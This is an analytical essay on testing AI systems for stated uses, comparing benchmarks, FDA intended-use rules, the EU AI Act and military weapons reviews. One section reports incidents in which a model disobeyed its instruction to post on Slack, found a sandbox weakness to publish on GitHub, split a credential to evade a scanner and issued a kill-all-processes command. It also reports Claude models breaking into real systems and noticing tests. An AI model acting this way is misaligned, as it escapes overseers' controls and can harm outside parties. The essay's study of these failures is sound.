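Evaluators can solve much of this problem by publishing a failure rate for each kind of case, so that buyers can weight the rates by their own mix of cases. Singapore AISI recommends choosing test cases from every category and breaking down the results by category. But this works only if buyers can predict which cases they will get and the failure rate in each category stays the same in use.

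A benchmark index hides such differences too, because it combines results from many tests. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather background information and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standard it expects of its employees.

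*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard. The previous versions of Astra and Fable had tied at 65% a month earlier, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

The index would therefore have misled Epoch about which model to use. The work tests cover one research organisation's tasks, judged by its standards, so they could also mislead other organisations. A law firm, for example, would have to run its own tests.

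### When people do the asking

The failure rate for one kind of case can also depend on who uses the model. Bean and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, which later appeared in Nature Medicine. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about people with medical symptoms. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong and what to do, with options from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance.

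The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever sources they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone, on average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
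| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms when describing the problem. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the person did not include it in their final answer.

Scores fell by about 60 points for identifying a condition and 12 for choosing the level of care, so an evaluator couldn't correct the models' own scores by subtracting a standard amount for human error. Tests with simulated patients, played by another language model, did not predict the human results either.

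All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms, so these percentages are not estimates of how people would do today. The experiment is still good evidence that a test of a model's medical knowledge leaves out something important, because both conditions used the same scenarios and models. Doctors might get different results with the same models, since they know which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to ignore.

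### When the software changes

The software that connects a model to its task can matter as much as the person using it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player must explore, work out the goal and reach it. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its report on the previous version. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. With the adapted set-up, the older Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the cost fell from about $26,000 to $19,000. At low reasoning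 effort, its score rose from 17.5% to 98%.

OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings switched on.

The set-up can even change which model comes first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard set-up with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But ARC Prize's results page, which gives one score per model, lists Astra at 100% and Fable at 97.72%.

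ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because the standard set-up compares models under the same conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model works with the features its developer built for it. A company whose product discards the model's reasoning after each request should pay more attention to the lower score. Someone who wants to know what a determined attacker could achieve should use the higher one, since the attacker can change the settings too.

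### Behaviour that appeared only in use

Even if we know the failure rate for every kind of case in a test, the model may behave in ways that the test never gave it a chance to show. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, the model did things that the company's existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

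In one case, OpenAI staff had the model compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, blocked access to GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and submitted its entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen its method and later used it in record-breaking entries.

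In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner detected an access credential in its code and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never saw the whole credential. It openly explained that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

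Tests made for short tasks can miss such behaviour partly because long tasks offer more chances for failure. If a model had a 0.1% chance of an unwanted action at each step, and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one over n steps would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 2% for 20 steps and 86% for 2,000. But the steps in OpenAI's examples were not independent, because the model kept returning to the same obstacle and learned from each failure. Even a very accurate failure rate from short tasks would therefore have been a poor guide.

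Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, which did no damage because it timed out. The replays are limited evidence that the safeguards would work elsewhere, because there were few of them and the model did not always repeat its original behaviour.

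Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own test. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but the tests were misconfigured and the models had internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

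Singapore AISI tells evaluators to isolate their tests from live systems, and Anthropic's testers thought they had. A certificate that approved a model only for use in an isolated environment could fail for the same reason if nobody checked that the environment was isolated.

Anthropic also concluded that the models in these incidents had recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, although it found no attempt at concealment. It is acceptable for a model to break into a simulated company when asked, but a model that ignores signs that the company is real could be dangerous in ordinary use.

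Models may also behave better when they think they are being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases in a British government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested.

### The costs of testing in context

Testing a model in the setting where people will use it takes a lot of work. Bean and colleagues needed almost 1,300 people to study three models on ten medical scenarios, and OpenAI has since replaced one of those models, GPT-4o, several times. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that Epoch's work tests take more effort than most standard benchmarks. A large hospital might be able to pay for a similar test, but a village clinic probably couldn't, and it would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model.

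Singapore AISI suggests that evaluators with little money start with a small sample of cases. This is good advice for finding common problems, but a small sample can easily miss rare ones. If a system passes 100 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a system that failed 3% of the time would have roughly a 5% chance of passing them all. At a 3% failure rate, a clinic that sees 10,000 patients a year could have about 300 failures.

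The results are also hard to compare. If one hospital reports that its system fails on 4% of cases and another reports 7%, the second may have sicker patients or stricter graders rather than a worse system. Singapore AISI lists this as an unsolved problem and wants shared standards for reporting results. Standard benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every model the same tasks under the same conditions. ARC Prize kept its standard set-up for this reason, even after the adapted one produced much higher scores.

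Context-bound testing is weakest against uses that nobody foresaw. The railway's evaluators would ask recruiters and managers what mattered to them, and those people would probably mention fairness, time and blame. They would have little reason to ask whether the chatbot could help an intruder attack the signalling system. A finding that the model lacks that ability would apply even if nobody had anticipated such an attack.

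OpenAI handles unforeseen behaviour by starting with limited, monitored use and pausing when something goes wrong, because it holds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do. This worked reasonably well with the long-running model because the company could see what the model was doing and cut off access. But the company found out about the GitHub entry only after the model had published it, and could not undo the disclosure to the other contestants who had read it.

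## How do regulators approve a product only for a stated use?

Medical regulators approve a product for a use its maker has declared, and they judge the maker's evidence against that use. A maker who wants to sell the same product for another use usually needs a new review. Regulators have worked this way for decades, so we know a good deal about how people get around such approvals. The European Union has adopted this approach for AI and added separate duties for general-purpose models.

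### The intended use of a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices, including some software. A device's intended use is what its maker means people to use it for. The FDA can infer this from the maker's own description, labels, advertisements and the circumstances of sale.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, is drafting common concepts for devices that contain AI. Its non-binding draft of 7 April 2026, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, defines validation as objective evidence that the requirements "for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled".

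The intended use determines what the maker has to measure. In one of IMDRF's examples, a thermometer could use the same model to report the temperature in degrees or to report only whether the patient has a fever. Testers would check the first use by measuring how many degrees the readings are off, and the second by counting missed fevers and false alarms. If the model always read 0.3 degrees too low, it might be accurate enough for the first use but still miss every patient whose temperature was less than 0.3 degrees above the fever threshold.

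Some uses require evidence about patients' health as well as the model's accuracy. Testers can check a program that marks possible cancers on scans by comparing its marks with the correct diagnoses. In an automated insulin pump, however, the model predicts blood sugar and another part of the device decides how much insulin to give. Testers may therefore need to find out whether the whole device improves patients' health.

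The standard a product must meet also depends on its use. IMDRF asks makers to consider how serious the illness is, whether a later check would catch an error, and whether treatment can start before a clinician has reviewed the output.

Users learn the conditions from the label. IMDRF suggests that makers state who should use the device, what qualifications they need and which patients it suits. Makers would also report how they tested the device and how well it performed, including in subgroups of patients. Such a label contains most of the information in the certificate described earlier, but gives performance and known limitations instead of a single maximum risk.

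Most medical devices that need review in the United States go through 510(k) clearance. The maker of a cleared device must apply again before making a major change to its intended use, or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model could have such an effect even if the label stayed the same.

The maker can avoid a new application for every update by asking the regulator to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. A plan might let the maker retrain a model on data from each hospital's patients. FDA accepted the first of these plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

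Such plans work less well when another company controls the model. IMDRF warns that a device can get worse when a supplier changes the general-purpose model inside it. The device maker is still legally responsible, so it needs to know how often the supplier updates the model and how long the supplier will support the current version.

### One model in two contexts

FDA has also proposed a way to judge AI models that produce evidence about drugs. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers models that help show whether a drug is safe, effective or well made, but not models used for drug discovery or for office work such as drafting an application. When FDA announced the proposal, it reported that it had received more than 500 drug and biological submissions with AI components since 2016.

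The proposal has seven steps. In the first, the company states the question that the model will help to answer. In FDA's example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to send low-risk participants home, so its question is which participants are low-risk.

The company then defines the context of use, meaning the model's exact role and any other evidence people will use alongside it. Here the model would predict each participant's risk from their characteristics and laboratory results, and that prediction alone would determine who went home.

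The third step is to assess "model risk", which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. The FDA says this is "not risk intrinsic to the model". In the example, the model decides alone and a mistake could kill someone, so influence, consequence and model risk are all high.

In the fourth step, the company plans how to show that the model is credible in that context. It describes the model, the training data and the tests, and explains why the test data resemble the cases the model will be used on. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. FDA would expect stricter pass marks and more detail for a high-risk model than for a low-risk one.

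The company carries out the plan, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and determines whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If the company or FDA finds the evidence insufficient, the company can test more rigorously, add training data, introduce controls or try a different kind of model. It can also rely less on the model by adding other evidence, or it can revise or abandon the context of use.

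Adding other evidence can greatly change what the company has to prove about the same model. Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that at most 1% of the people who will have the reaction are sent home. If the model alone decides who is sent home, it must miss no more than 1% of them, so the company would need to test it on 299 people who had the reaction without a single miss. A model that missed 1% would pass that test just under 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹).

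Now suppose the hospital adds a blood test that catches 90% of the people the model misses, and sends home only those who pass both checks. The model can now miss up to 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. Since 0.9²⁹ is also just under 5%, the company needs only 29 cases to test the model, about a tenth as many as before. But it also needs evidence that the blood test catches 90% of the people *whom the model misses*, because the calculation is wrong if both checks fail on the same unusual patients.

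The blood test reduces the model's influence. The consequences of a wrong decision are as serious as before, so if the influence is now low, the model risk falls from high to medium. FDA also gives a medium risk rating to an AI system that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, because staff also measure a sample from each batch.

This guidance was still a draft when Covington referred to it on 24 August 2026. A month earlier, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. Even a final version would be a set of recommendations, and companies could use another approach that satisfied the law.

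### Off-label use

Once FDA has approved a drug for one illness, American doctors may generally prescribe it for other illnesses, at different doses, or to patients the approval does not cover. This practice, called off-label use, is legal because FDA regulates products and the companies that sell them, and leaves the practice of medicine largely to the states.

A drug's maker may not promote it for unapproved uses. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle a case that included its promotion of the antidepressant Paxil for children, for whom FDA had not approved it. However, companies may give doctors some scientific information about unapproved uses. Also in 2012, in *United States v. Caronia*, a federal appeals court relied on free-speech grounds to overturn a salesman's conviction for promoting a drug for unapproved uses.

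*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) provides the best-known estimate of how common off-label use is. It compares the approved uses of 160 common drugs with the diagnoses that American doctors recorded in a 2001 survey. About 21% of the use, or some 150 million cases, was off-label. Of that off-label use, 73% had little or no scientific support, which amounts to about 15% of all use of these drugs.

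*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale et al., 2016) followed 46,021 patients of clinics in Quebec, where doctors had to record the reason for each prescription. About 12% of prescriptions were off-label. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that adverse events were 44% more frequent with off-label use than with approved use. But they found no clear difference from approved use when strong evidence supported the off-label use.

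Both studies are old, and they covered different countries and drugs, so neither gives today's rate. They still show that approval for a stated use controls what a company may claim much better than it controls what doctors prescribe. Off-label prescribing can be good for patients, because companies seldom run trials in children or people with rare diseases, and an off-label drug may be the best treatment available. But a company that already profits from off-label sales has less reason to pay for a trial that might show the drug does not work for that use.

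### A chatbot with no approved medical use

The FDA has not approved general chatbots for any medical use, so asking one about chest pain is not off-label use. When MedTech Dive asked about generative AI, the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. Commercial chatbots do not currently fall under its oversight, but people still use them for health problems. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee that nearly a quarter of language-model users in one study had used a model for mental health.

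Unlike patients prescribed a drug off-label, the chatbot's users also lack the safeguard of a doctor who has medical training, can examine them and can be sued for negligence. Someone using the chatbot at home may leave out the symptom that matters, as some participants did in the experiment by Bean and colleagues.

The provider of a hosted chatbot has an advantage over a drug company because it can see what people ask. IMDRF suggests that makers of generative devices collect prompts and responses, with privacy safeguards, and look for use beyond the intended purpose. They could sort prompts by risk and send worrying cases to a human reviewer. A chatbot company could do the same and then block dangerous requests, add protections or apply for approval. Blocking every medical question would be a mistake, since many people only want to know what a word in a doctor's letter means.

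A disclaimer that the chatbot is not for medical use shouldn't by itself determine its intended use. If the company advertised the chatbot as a way to diagnose illness, FDA could treat the advertisement as evidence of intended use. Intended use would be harder to establish if the company merely knew that many people asked for diagnoses.

Companies have good reason to stay on the unregulated side of this line. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by doing administrative work. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature that gives personal wellness recommendations and said it did not need to submit it for review before release. FDA has also relaxed oversight of tools whose analysis clinicians can check for themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health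 care*.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices. The agency would assess risk by how far the software directs or takes action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the agency modeled its testing approach on how doctors qualify. A device would first take benchmark tests, similar to exams, of its clinical knowledge and safety. Its maker might then try it on past patients' records, with actors playing patients, or in a clinic where staff do not act on its output. After release, the device would be re-evaluated periodically.

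The device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, even if another company supplied the model inside it. The supplier could voluntarily give FDA a confidential file about the model, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. This would save some repeated paperwork, but it would not mean FDA had approved the model. Aviation regulators go further by approving an aircraft's design separately from the airline that flies it.

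FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That would suit devices with too many possible inputs to test, but it would expose patients to faults that testers had not found. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is for discussion only and does not change policy. Covington points out that it also does not resolve which functions count as medical devices. A company might therefore get approval for a cautious symptom checker while the same model answered the same questions in an ordinary chatbot. A patient who disliked the checker's advice could use the chatbot instead.

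### The EU AI Act's two tracks

The EU AI Act deals with part of this problem by placing duties on both the model and its uses.

| | General-purpose models | High-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of models that can perform a wide range of tasks | Mainly providers of systems whose intended purpose is on a list, or that serve as safety components of certain regulated products |
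| Main duties | Document the model, inform downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Manage risks, check data quality, keep logs, write instructions, allow human oversight and ensure accuracy and security |
| Further duties | For models with "systemic risk": evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it | Assess whether the system meets the requirements before sale, and again after a substantial modification |
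| Start date | 2 August 2025 | 2 December 2027 for listed purposes; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply however the models are used. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the kind of threshold that Wang and colleagues criticise. Providers of such models must test them and notify the European Commission, but they do not need a certificate before release.

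Under the EU AI Act, the duties for a high-risk system depend on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. Regulators can look for this purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act's list of high-risk purposes includes ranking job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and marking students' exams. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. For most of the listed purposes, though, the provider checks its own compliance, so an outside body may not have approved the system.

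Article 25 applies when someone gives an existing system a new purpose. Suppose the railway in Holmes and colleagues' example bought a general chatbot meant for writing and research, and adapted it to rank job applicants. This change would make the system high-risk, so the railway would legally become its provider. Before using it, the railway would have to manage its risks, document it and show that it met the requirements. A company also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

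This rule is stricter than the one on off-label prescribing, because a user who changes the product's purpose takes on the maker's duties. That is fair in that the railway knows how it hires, but it may know little about the model. The chatbot's original provider must therefore share the necessary information and give reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious provider could put that prohibition in its terms, and a customer who ignored it would take on all the duties without a right to this help.

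The model's maker has a separate duty to inform developers who build on its model. It must describe the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, its acceptable-use policy, its inputs and outputs, and the data used to train it. This information should help developers understand the model's abilities and limits. The maker does not have to test the model for each developer's purpose, so the railway would still have to find out whether the model ranks applicants fairly.

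Article 25 would be hard to enforce against casual use. A manager who pastes 40 job applications into a chatbot and asks for the best five might make the company a provider without anyone in its legal department knowing. Private individuals are outside most of these duties because the Act does not count someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot to diagnose their chest pain, for example, takes on no duties.

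The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed purposes and in August 2027 for regulated products. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to the dates in the table, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, the duties that the railway would take on under Article 25 do not apply. Europe's rules for general-purpose models already apply, but most of its rules based on intended purpose do not. There is no evidence yet of how well Article 25 works.

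### Providers, purposes and withdrawal

Approval for a stated use works only if a regulator can identify someone responsible for the product. Medical device law makes the manufacturer responsible, although IMDRF acknowledges that manufacturers may depend on hospitals for much of the data they need to monitor a device. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, changing an AI system's purpose can make whoever changed it the new provider, who is then responsible for the system. Neither approach helps much if the responsible person is anonymous, has no money or lives outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

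The provider must also declare a purpose narrow enough to test. A drug company has a reason to do this because it cannot sell a new drug without an approved use, but a chatbot company can already sell its product for almost anything. If it declared a medical purpose, it would have to pay for trials, while its competitors' chatbots could keep answering medical questions without them. Regulators could reduce this advantage by inferring a product's purpose from what it regularly does, as well as from what its maker claims. But companies might then block harmless questions to avoid being regulated.

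Finally, the regulator needs a way to stop sales or use if a product proves dangerous. European authorities will be able to order a high-risk system off the market, and the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The provider can comply by switching off a hosted model, but it cannot recall published weights. Lenz thinks the US FDA may need new legal powers to carry out some of its ideas for controlling generative devices after sale, and a senator has released draft legislation to give the agency more authority over AI, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported.

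The EU AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same system to hospitals and armies, the Act covers the civilian use. But an army that adapts a civilian system only for military use does not become a provider under Article 25. The conditions on the military use have to come from elsewhere, such as the state's legal review of its weapons.

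## How do weapons reviews set conditions of use, and do they work for AI?

A weapons review is a legal check that a state makes on a new weapon before its armed forces use it. Reviewers can approve the weapon subject to conditions, such as a minimum distance from civilians, and commanders can turn those conditions into orders.

The duty to review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 member states. A state must determine whether using a new weapon "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the protocol or by any other international law that binds it. The duty also covers new methods of warfare, such as high-altitude bombing, and new "means of warfare", such as equipment that helps forces attack but is not itself a weapon. It applies in peacetime and begins as soon as a state studies the weapon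 (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*), when the design is still cheap to change.

### Lawful in some uses, unlawful in others

Reviewers can reach three possible answers under the phrase "in some or all circumstances". If every expected use of a weapon would be illegal, as with poison gas, the state must not use it. If only some uses would be illegal, the state can adopt the weapon and forbid those uses. If no expected use would be illegal, the reviewers have nothing specific to forbid.

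Most weapons are lawful in some uses and unlawful in others. A soldier may shoot an enemy fighter with a rifle, but not one who has surrendered. Police may use tear gas on a riot, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. Buchan thinks a reviewer of an autonomous incendiary weapon should forbid its use against people, because burns cause unnecessary suffering, but could allow its use against empty buildings and vehicles.

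Reviewers consider how the armed forces would normally use a weapon and leave out possible misuse. A soldier can murder a prisoner with almost any weapon, so a reviewer who counted every misuse would have to reject almost every weapon. Even an approval with no special conditions is therefore conditional, because it assumes that soldiers will obey the law of war. A general certification would have to cover misuse such as murder too.

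OpenAI cannot assume this about its users, which is why its capability thresholds account for deliberate misuse. A state has better grounds to assume it because it chooses its soldiers, trains them and can put them on trial.

Some legal questions cannot be answered until a battle. For example, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and a reviewer cannot know years in advance how many civilians will be near a target. But if a weapon has a wide blast, the reviewer can see that it will make the rule harder to follow, and can warn commanders or limit where they use it.

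### How a Dutch condition becomes an order

Governments rarely explain how they review weapons. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), from a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the procedure in nine countries, using a questionnaire sent to the authorities in each. The Dutch answers explain most clearly how a condition of use reaches the people who must follow it.

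Suppose the Dutch army wants to buy a new mortar shell whose fragments can kill people 200 metres away. The army sends a request to an advisory commission that the defence minister created in 1978. A working group with legal, medical and technical members, and representatives of each armed service, then investigates the shell.

The working group may use the manufacturer's technical data, but it never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is legal. If the data are inadequate, it can ask the army, the manufacturer or an independent laboratory to run more tests. It can give some weight to another government's review if that government explains its reasoning or has proved reliable before.

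The working group then drafts an opinion, which might recommend approving the shell on condition that crews do not fire it at anything within 300 metres of an occupied civilian building. The commission, chaired by the Chief of Defence, must agree unanimously before the opinion goes to the minister, whose decision binds the armed forces. The 300-metre rule then goes into the shell's operating instructions or a directive from the Chief of Defence, and every mortar crew must follow it.

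The commission can recommend approving a weapon, approving it with conditions or rejecting it. By 2017 it had approved very few types of weapon or ammunition without conditions. Its rejections are harder to count, because staff warn the armed service early if rejection is likely. The service can then withdraw the request or propose something else, and no formal rejection appears in the records.

An opinion can also require the commission to review the weapon again after a set time. The commission can reopen old opinions, and it extensively rewrote one in 2015.

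The Dutch answers are good evidence that an approving body can attach conditions to nearly everything it approves without stopping purchases. They do not show that mortar crews obey the conditions, because the questionnaire covered procedures and the governments answered it themselves.

### Doctrine, redesign and legal advice

Other countries give their reviewers different powers. The table shows how five of them worked in 2017.

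| Country | What reviewers can do if only some uses are lawful | Force of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Recommend doctrine and training that keep soldiers to the lawful uses | Advisory, but commanders usually follow it |
| Germany | Provide a basis for rules on using the weapon | Binding by default |
| New Zealand | Attach limits on use | Binding, with no appeal |
| Sweden | Encourage the agency to change the design or limit the use | Advisory, and the agency can appeal to the government |
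| United States | Advise on training, doctrine or rules of engagement | The lawyer generally cannot impose conditions alone |

Belgium's work on less-lethal projectiles is an example of how a test result can become a condition of use. These projectiles are meant to hurt or stop people without killing them, but they hit harder at close range. Belgian researchers fired them at substitutes for the human body and built numerical models of the impact. The reviewers used the results to suggest lawful ways of using such weapons and recommended guidelines that included safety distances.

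The Belgian approach depends on soldiers remembering their training. Sweden's reviewers can instead propose changes to the weapon, which may protect people even when a soldier forgets the rules. For instance, if a mine switches itself off after a month, nobody has to remember to collect it. The Swedish reviewers dealt with only two or three weapons a year, so they had time to discuss changes with the agency.

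Germany will introduce a weapon only if soldiers could use it lawfully in a sufficiently broad range of realistic operations. This rule is sensible because without it, a reviewer could approve almost anything by adding enough conditions. A bomb that was lawful only in an empty desert might pass, but an army that owned thousands of them would be tempted to use them elsewhere.

In the United States, reviewing a weapon and writing the rules for its use are separate jobs. A lawyer determines whether the purchase is lawful, identifies any legal restrictions on that type of weapon, and can advise that soldiers need special training. But commanders and other officials write the rules of engagement, and a different lawyer may check them. A good legal review could therefore have little effect if nobody passes its advice on.

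The American army, navy and air force must each get their own legal review, even if they buy the same weapon. Their lawyers often share earlier reviews, but one service's approval does not count as another's. Separate reviews make sense if the services would use the weapon differently. A missile that the navy fires at warships on the open sea might raise new legal questions if the army fired it at vehicles in a town.

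Some practice has changed since 2017. In 2024, Australia published a guide that, according to Buchan, lets reviewers find a weapon "generally lawful" and list considerations for its use. The guide also extends the review of autonomous weapons over their whole life, from design to service with the armed forces.

### The 1% rule for cluster munitions

A condition of use can also be a numerical limit. A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. In 2008 the Pentagon decided that, after 2018, American forces would use only cluster munitions that left at most 1% of their bomblets unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments".

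If a battery fired 20 rockets with 600 bomblets each, it would scatter 12,000 bomblets. It would leave 120 unexploded at the 1% limit and 600 at a 5% failure rate.

The phrase about operational environments is important because bomblets fail more often on soft ground. Suppose that 0.5% fail on hard ground and 4% fail in mud. If the army expects to fire nine-tenths of them at hard ground, the average failure rate is:

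> 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.85%

The munition passes if the limit applies to the average but fails if it applies to each environment separately. With equal use on hard ground and mud, the average would be 2.25%, so the munition would fail either way.

The army could also declare that it intends to use the munition only on hard ground. The munition would then pass easily, but the declaration would protect people only if crews avoided muddy fields. A certifier who sets a numerical limit for an AI system has the same problem if the developer chooses the test environments.

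The Pentagon abandoned the rule before it took full effect. Until the end of 2018, senior commanders could approve the use of munitions that exceeded the limit. In November 2017, the Pentagon issued a new policy that let commanders keep approving the older munitions until better ones replaced them. New purchases had to meet the 1% limit or have other features that made unexploded bomblets less dangerous. The military had too few replacements and did not want to give up the weapons it had.

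The limit was clear, and testers could measure it by counting bomblets on a firing range. But it was the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon could change it without anyone else's consent when it became inconvenient. OpenAI can change its own framework in the same way.

### Few reviewers and little outside checking

As of 2019, researchers knew of fewer than 20 countries that reviewed new weapons, according to a count Buchan cites. Even if all of them had joined Additional Protocol I, they would make up less than 12% of its members. Other countries may hold reviews in secret, but Buchan thinks many are probably breaking their obligation.

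The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both review weapons anyway. The United States does this as a matter of policy and rejects the view that Article 36 reflects a customary rule that binds every state. In its view, then, it could stop its reviews without breaking international law.

States that do review weapons decide how thorough to be. The treaty does not require a standing committee, so a single official can carry out a review. Buchan thinks even a commander in the field could do so with a legal adviser. He doubts a commander's review would work for complicated AI, because the commander would probably lack the technical knowledge and could not easily consult the engineers.

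Most reviews stay secret for reasons of national security. Sweden is a partial exception, since anyone can ask for documents that the government has not classified. No international body checks the reviews, and a state that badly wants a weapon decides for itself whether the weapon is lawful. Outsiders usually cannot see what the reviewers tested, what conditions they set or whether soldiers kept to them. Weapons reviews are less transparent than OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI publishes many of its results.

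Secrecy also makes it impossible to measure how much good the conditions do. A researcher would want to compare civilian deaths from similar weapons with and without conditions, but the conditions are in restricted files. The case for weapons reviews therefore rests mainly on how they are supposed to work.

### Predicting what an AI weapon will do

Reviewers can predict the effects of a mortar shell from its weight, fuse and explosive. The effects of an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, are harder to predict because they also depend on what its software recognises.

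Buchan points out that engineers often cannot explain why a modern AI system made a particular choice. If a weapon distinguishes fighters from civilians very well in tests but there is no technical explanation for how it does so, he thinks its success may be "more luck than judgement". This is too pessimistic if the tests were large and realistic. Doctors have used some medicines safely for decades without knowing exactly how they worked. An explanation is most useful when reviewers need to know whether the weapon will also work somewhere unlike the test site.

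Test results may not carry over to a battlefield for other reasons too. The training data may leave out the kinds of people and places found there, and some systems keep learning after deployment. Enemies will also try to fool the software. Buchan describes how someone could alter the appearance of a school bus so that the software misidentifies it as a military vehicle.

The Dutch reviewers usually leave a weapon's reliability to the officials who buy it. This is reasonable for a rifle that sometimes jams, because jamming does not redirect its fire at someone else. But an autonomous weapon may attack a civilian if its recognition software fails, so its reliability is part of the legal question.

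A reviewer who remains unsure about a weapon can still set strict conditions on its use. Buchan suggests allowing it only for defence, only in stable and predictable surroundings, or only under direct human control. If the engineers cannot make these restrictions work, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

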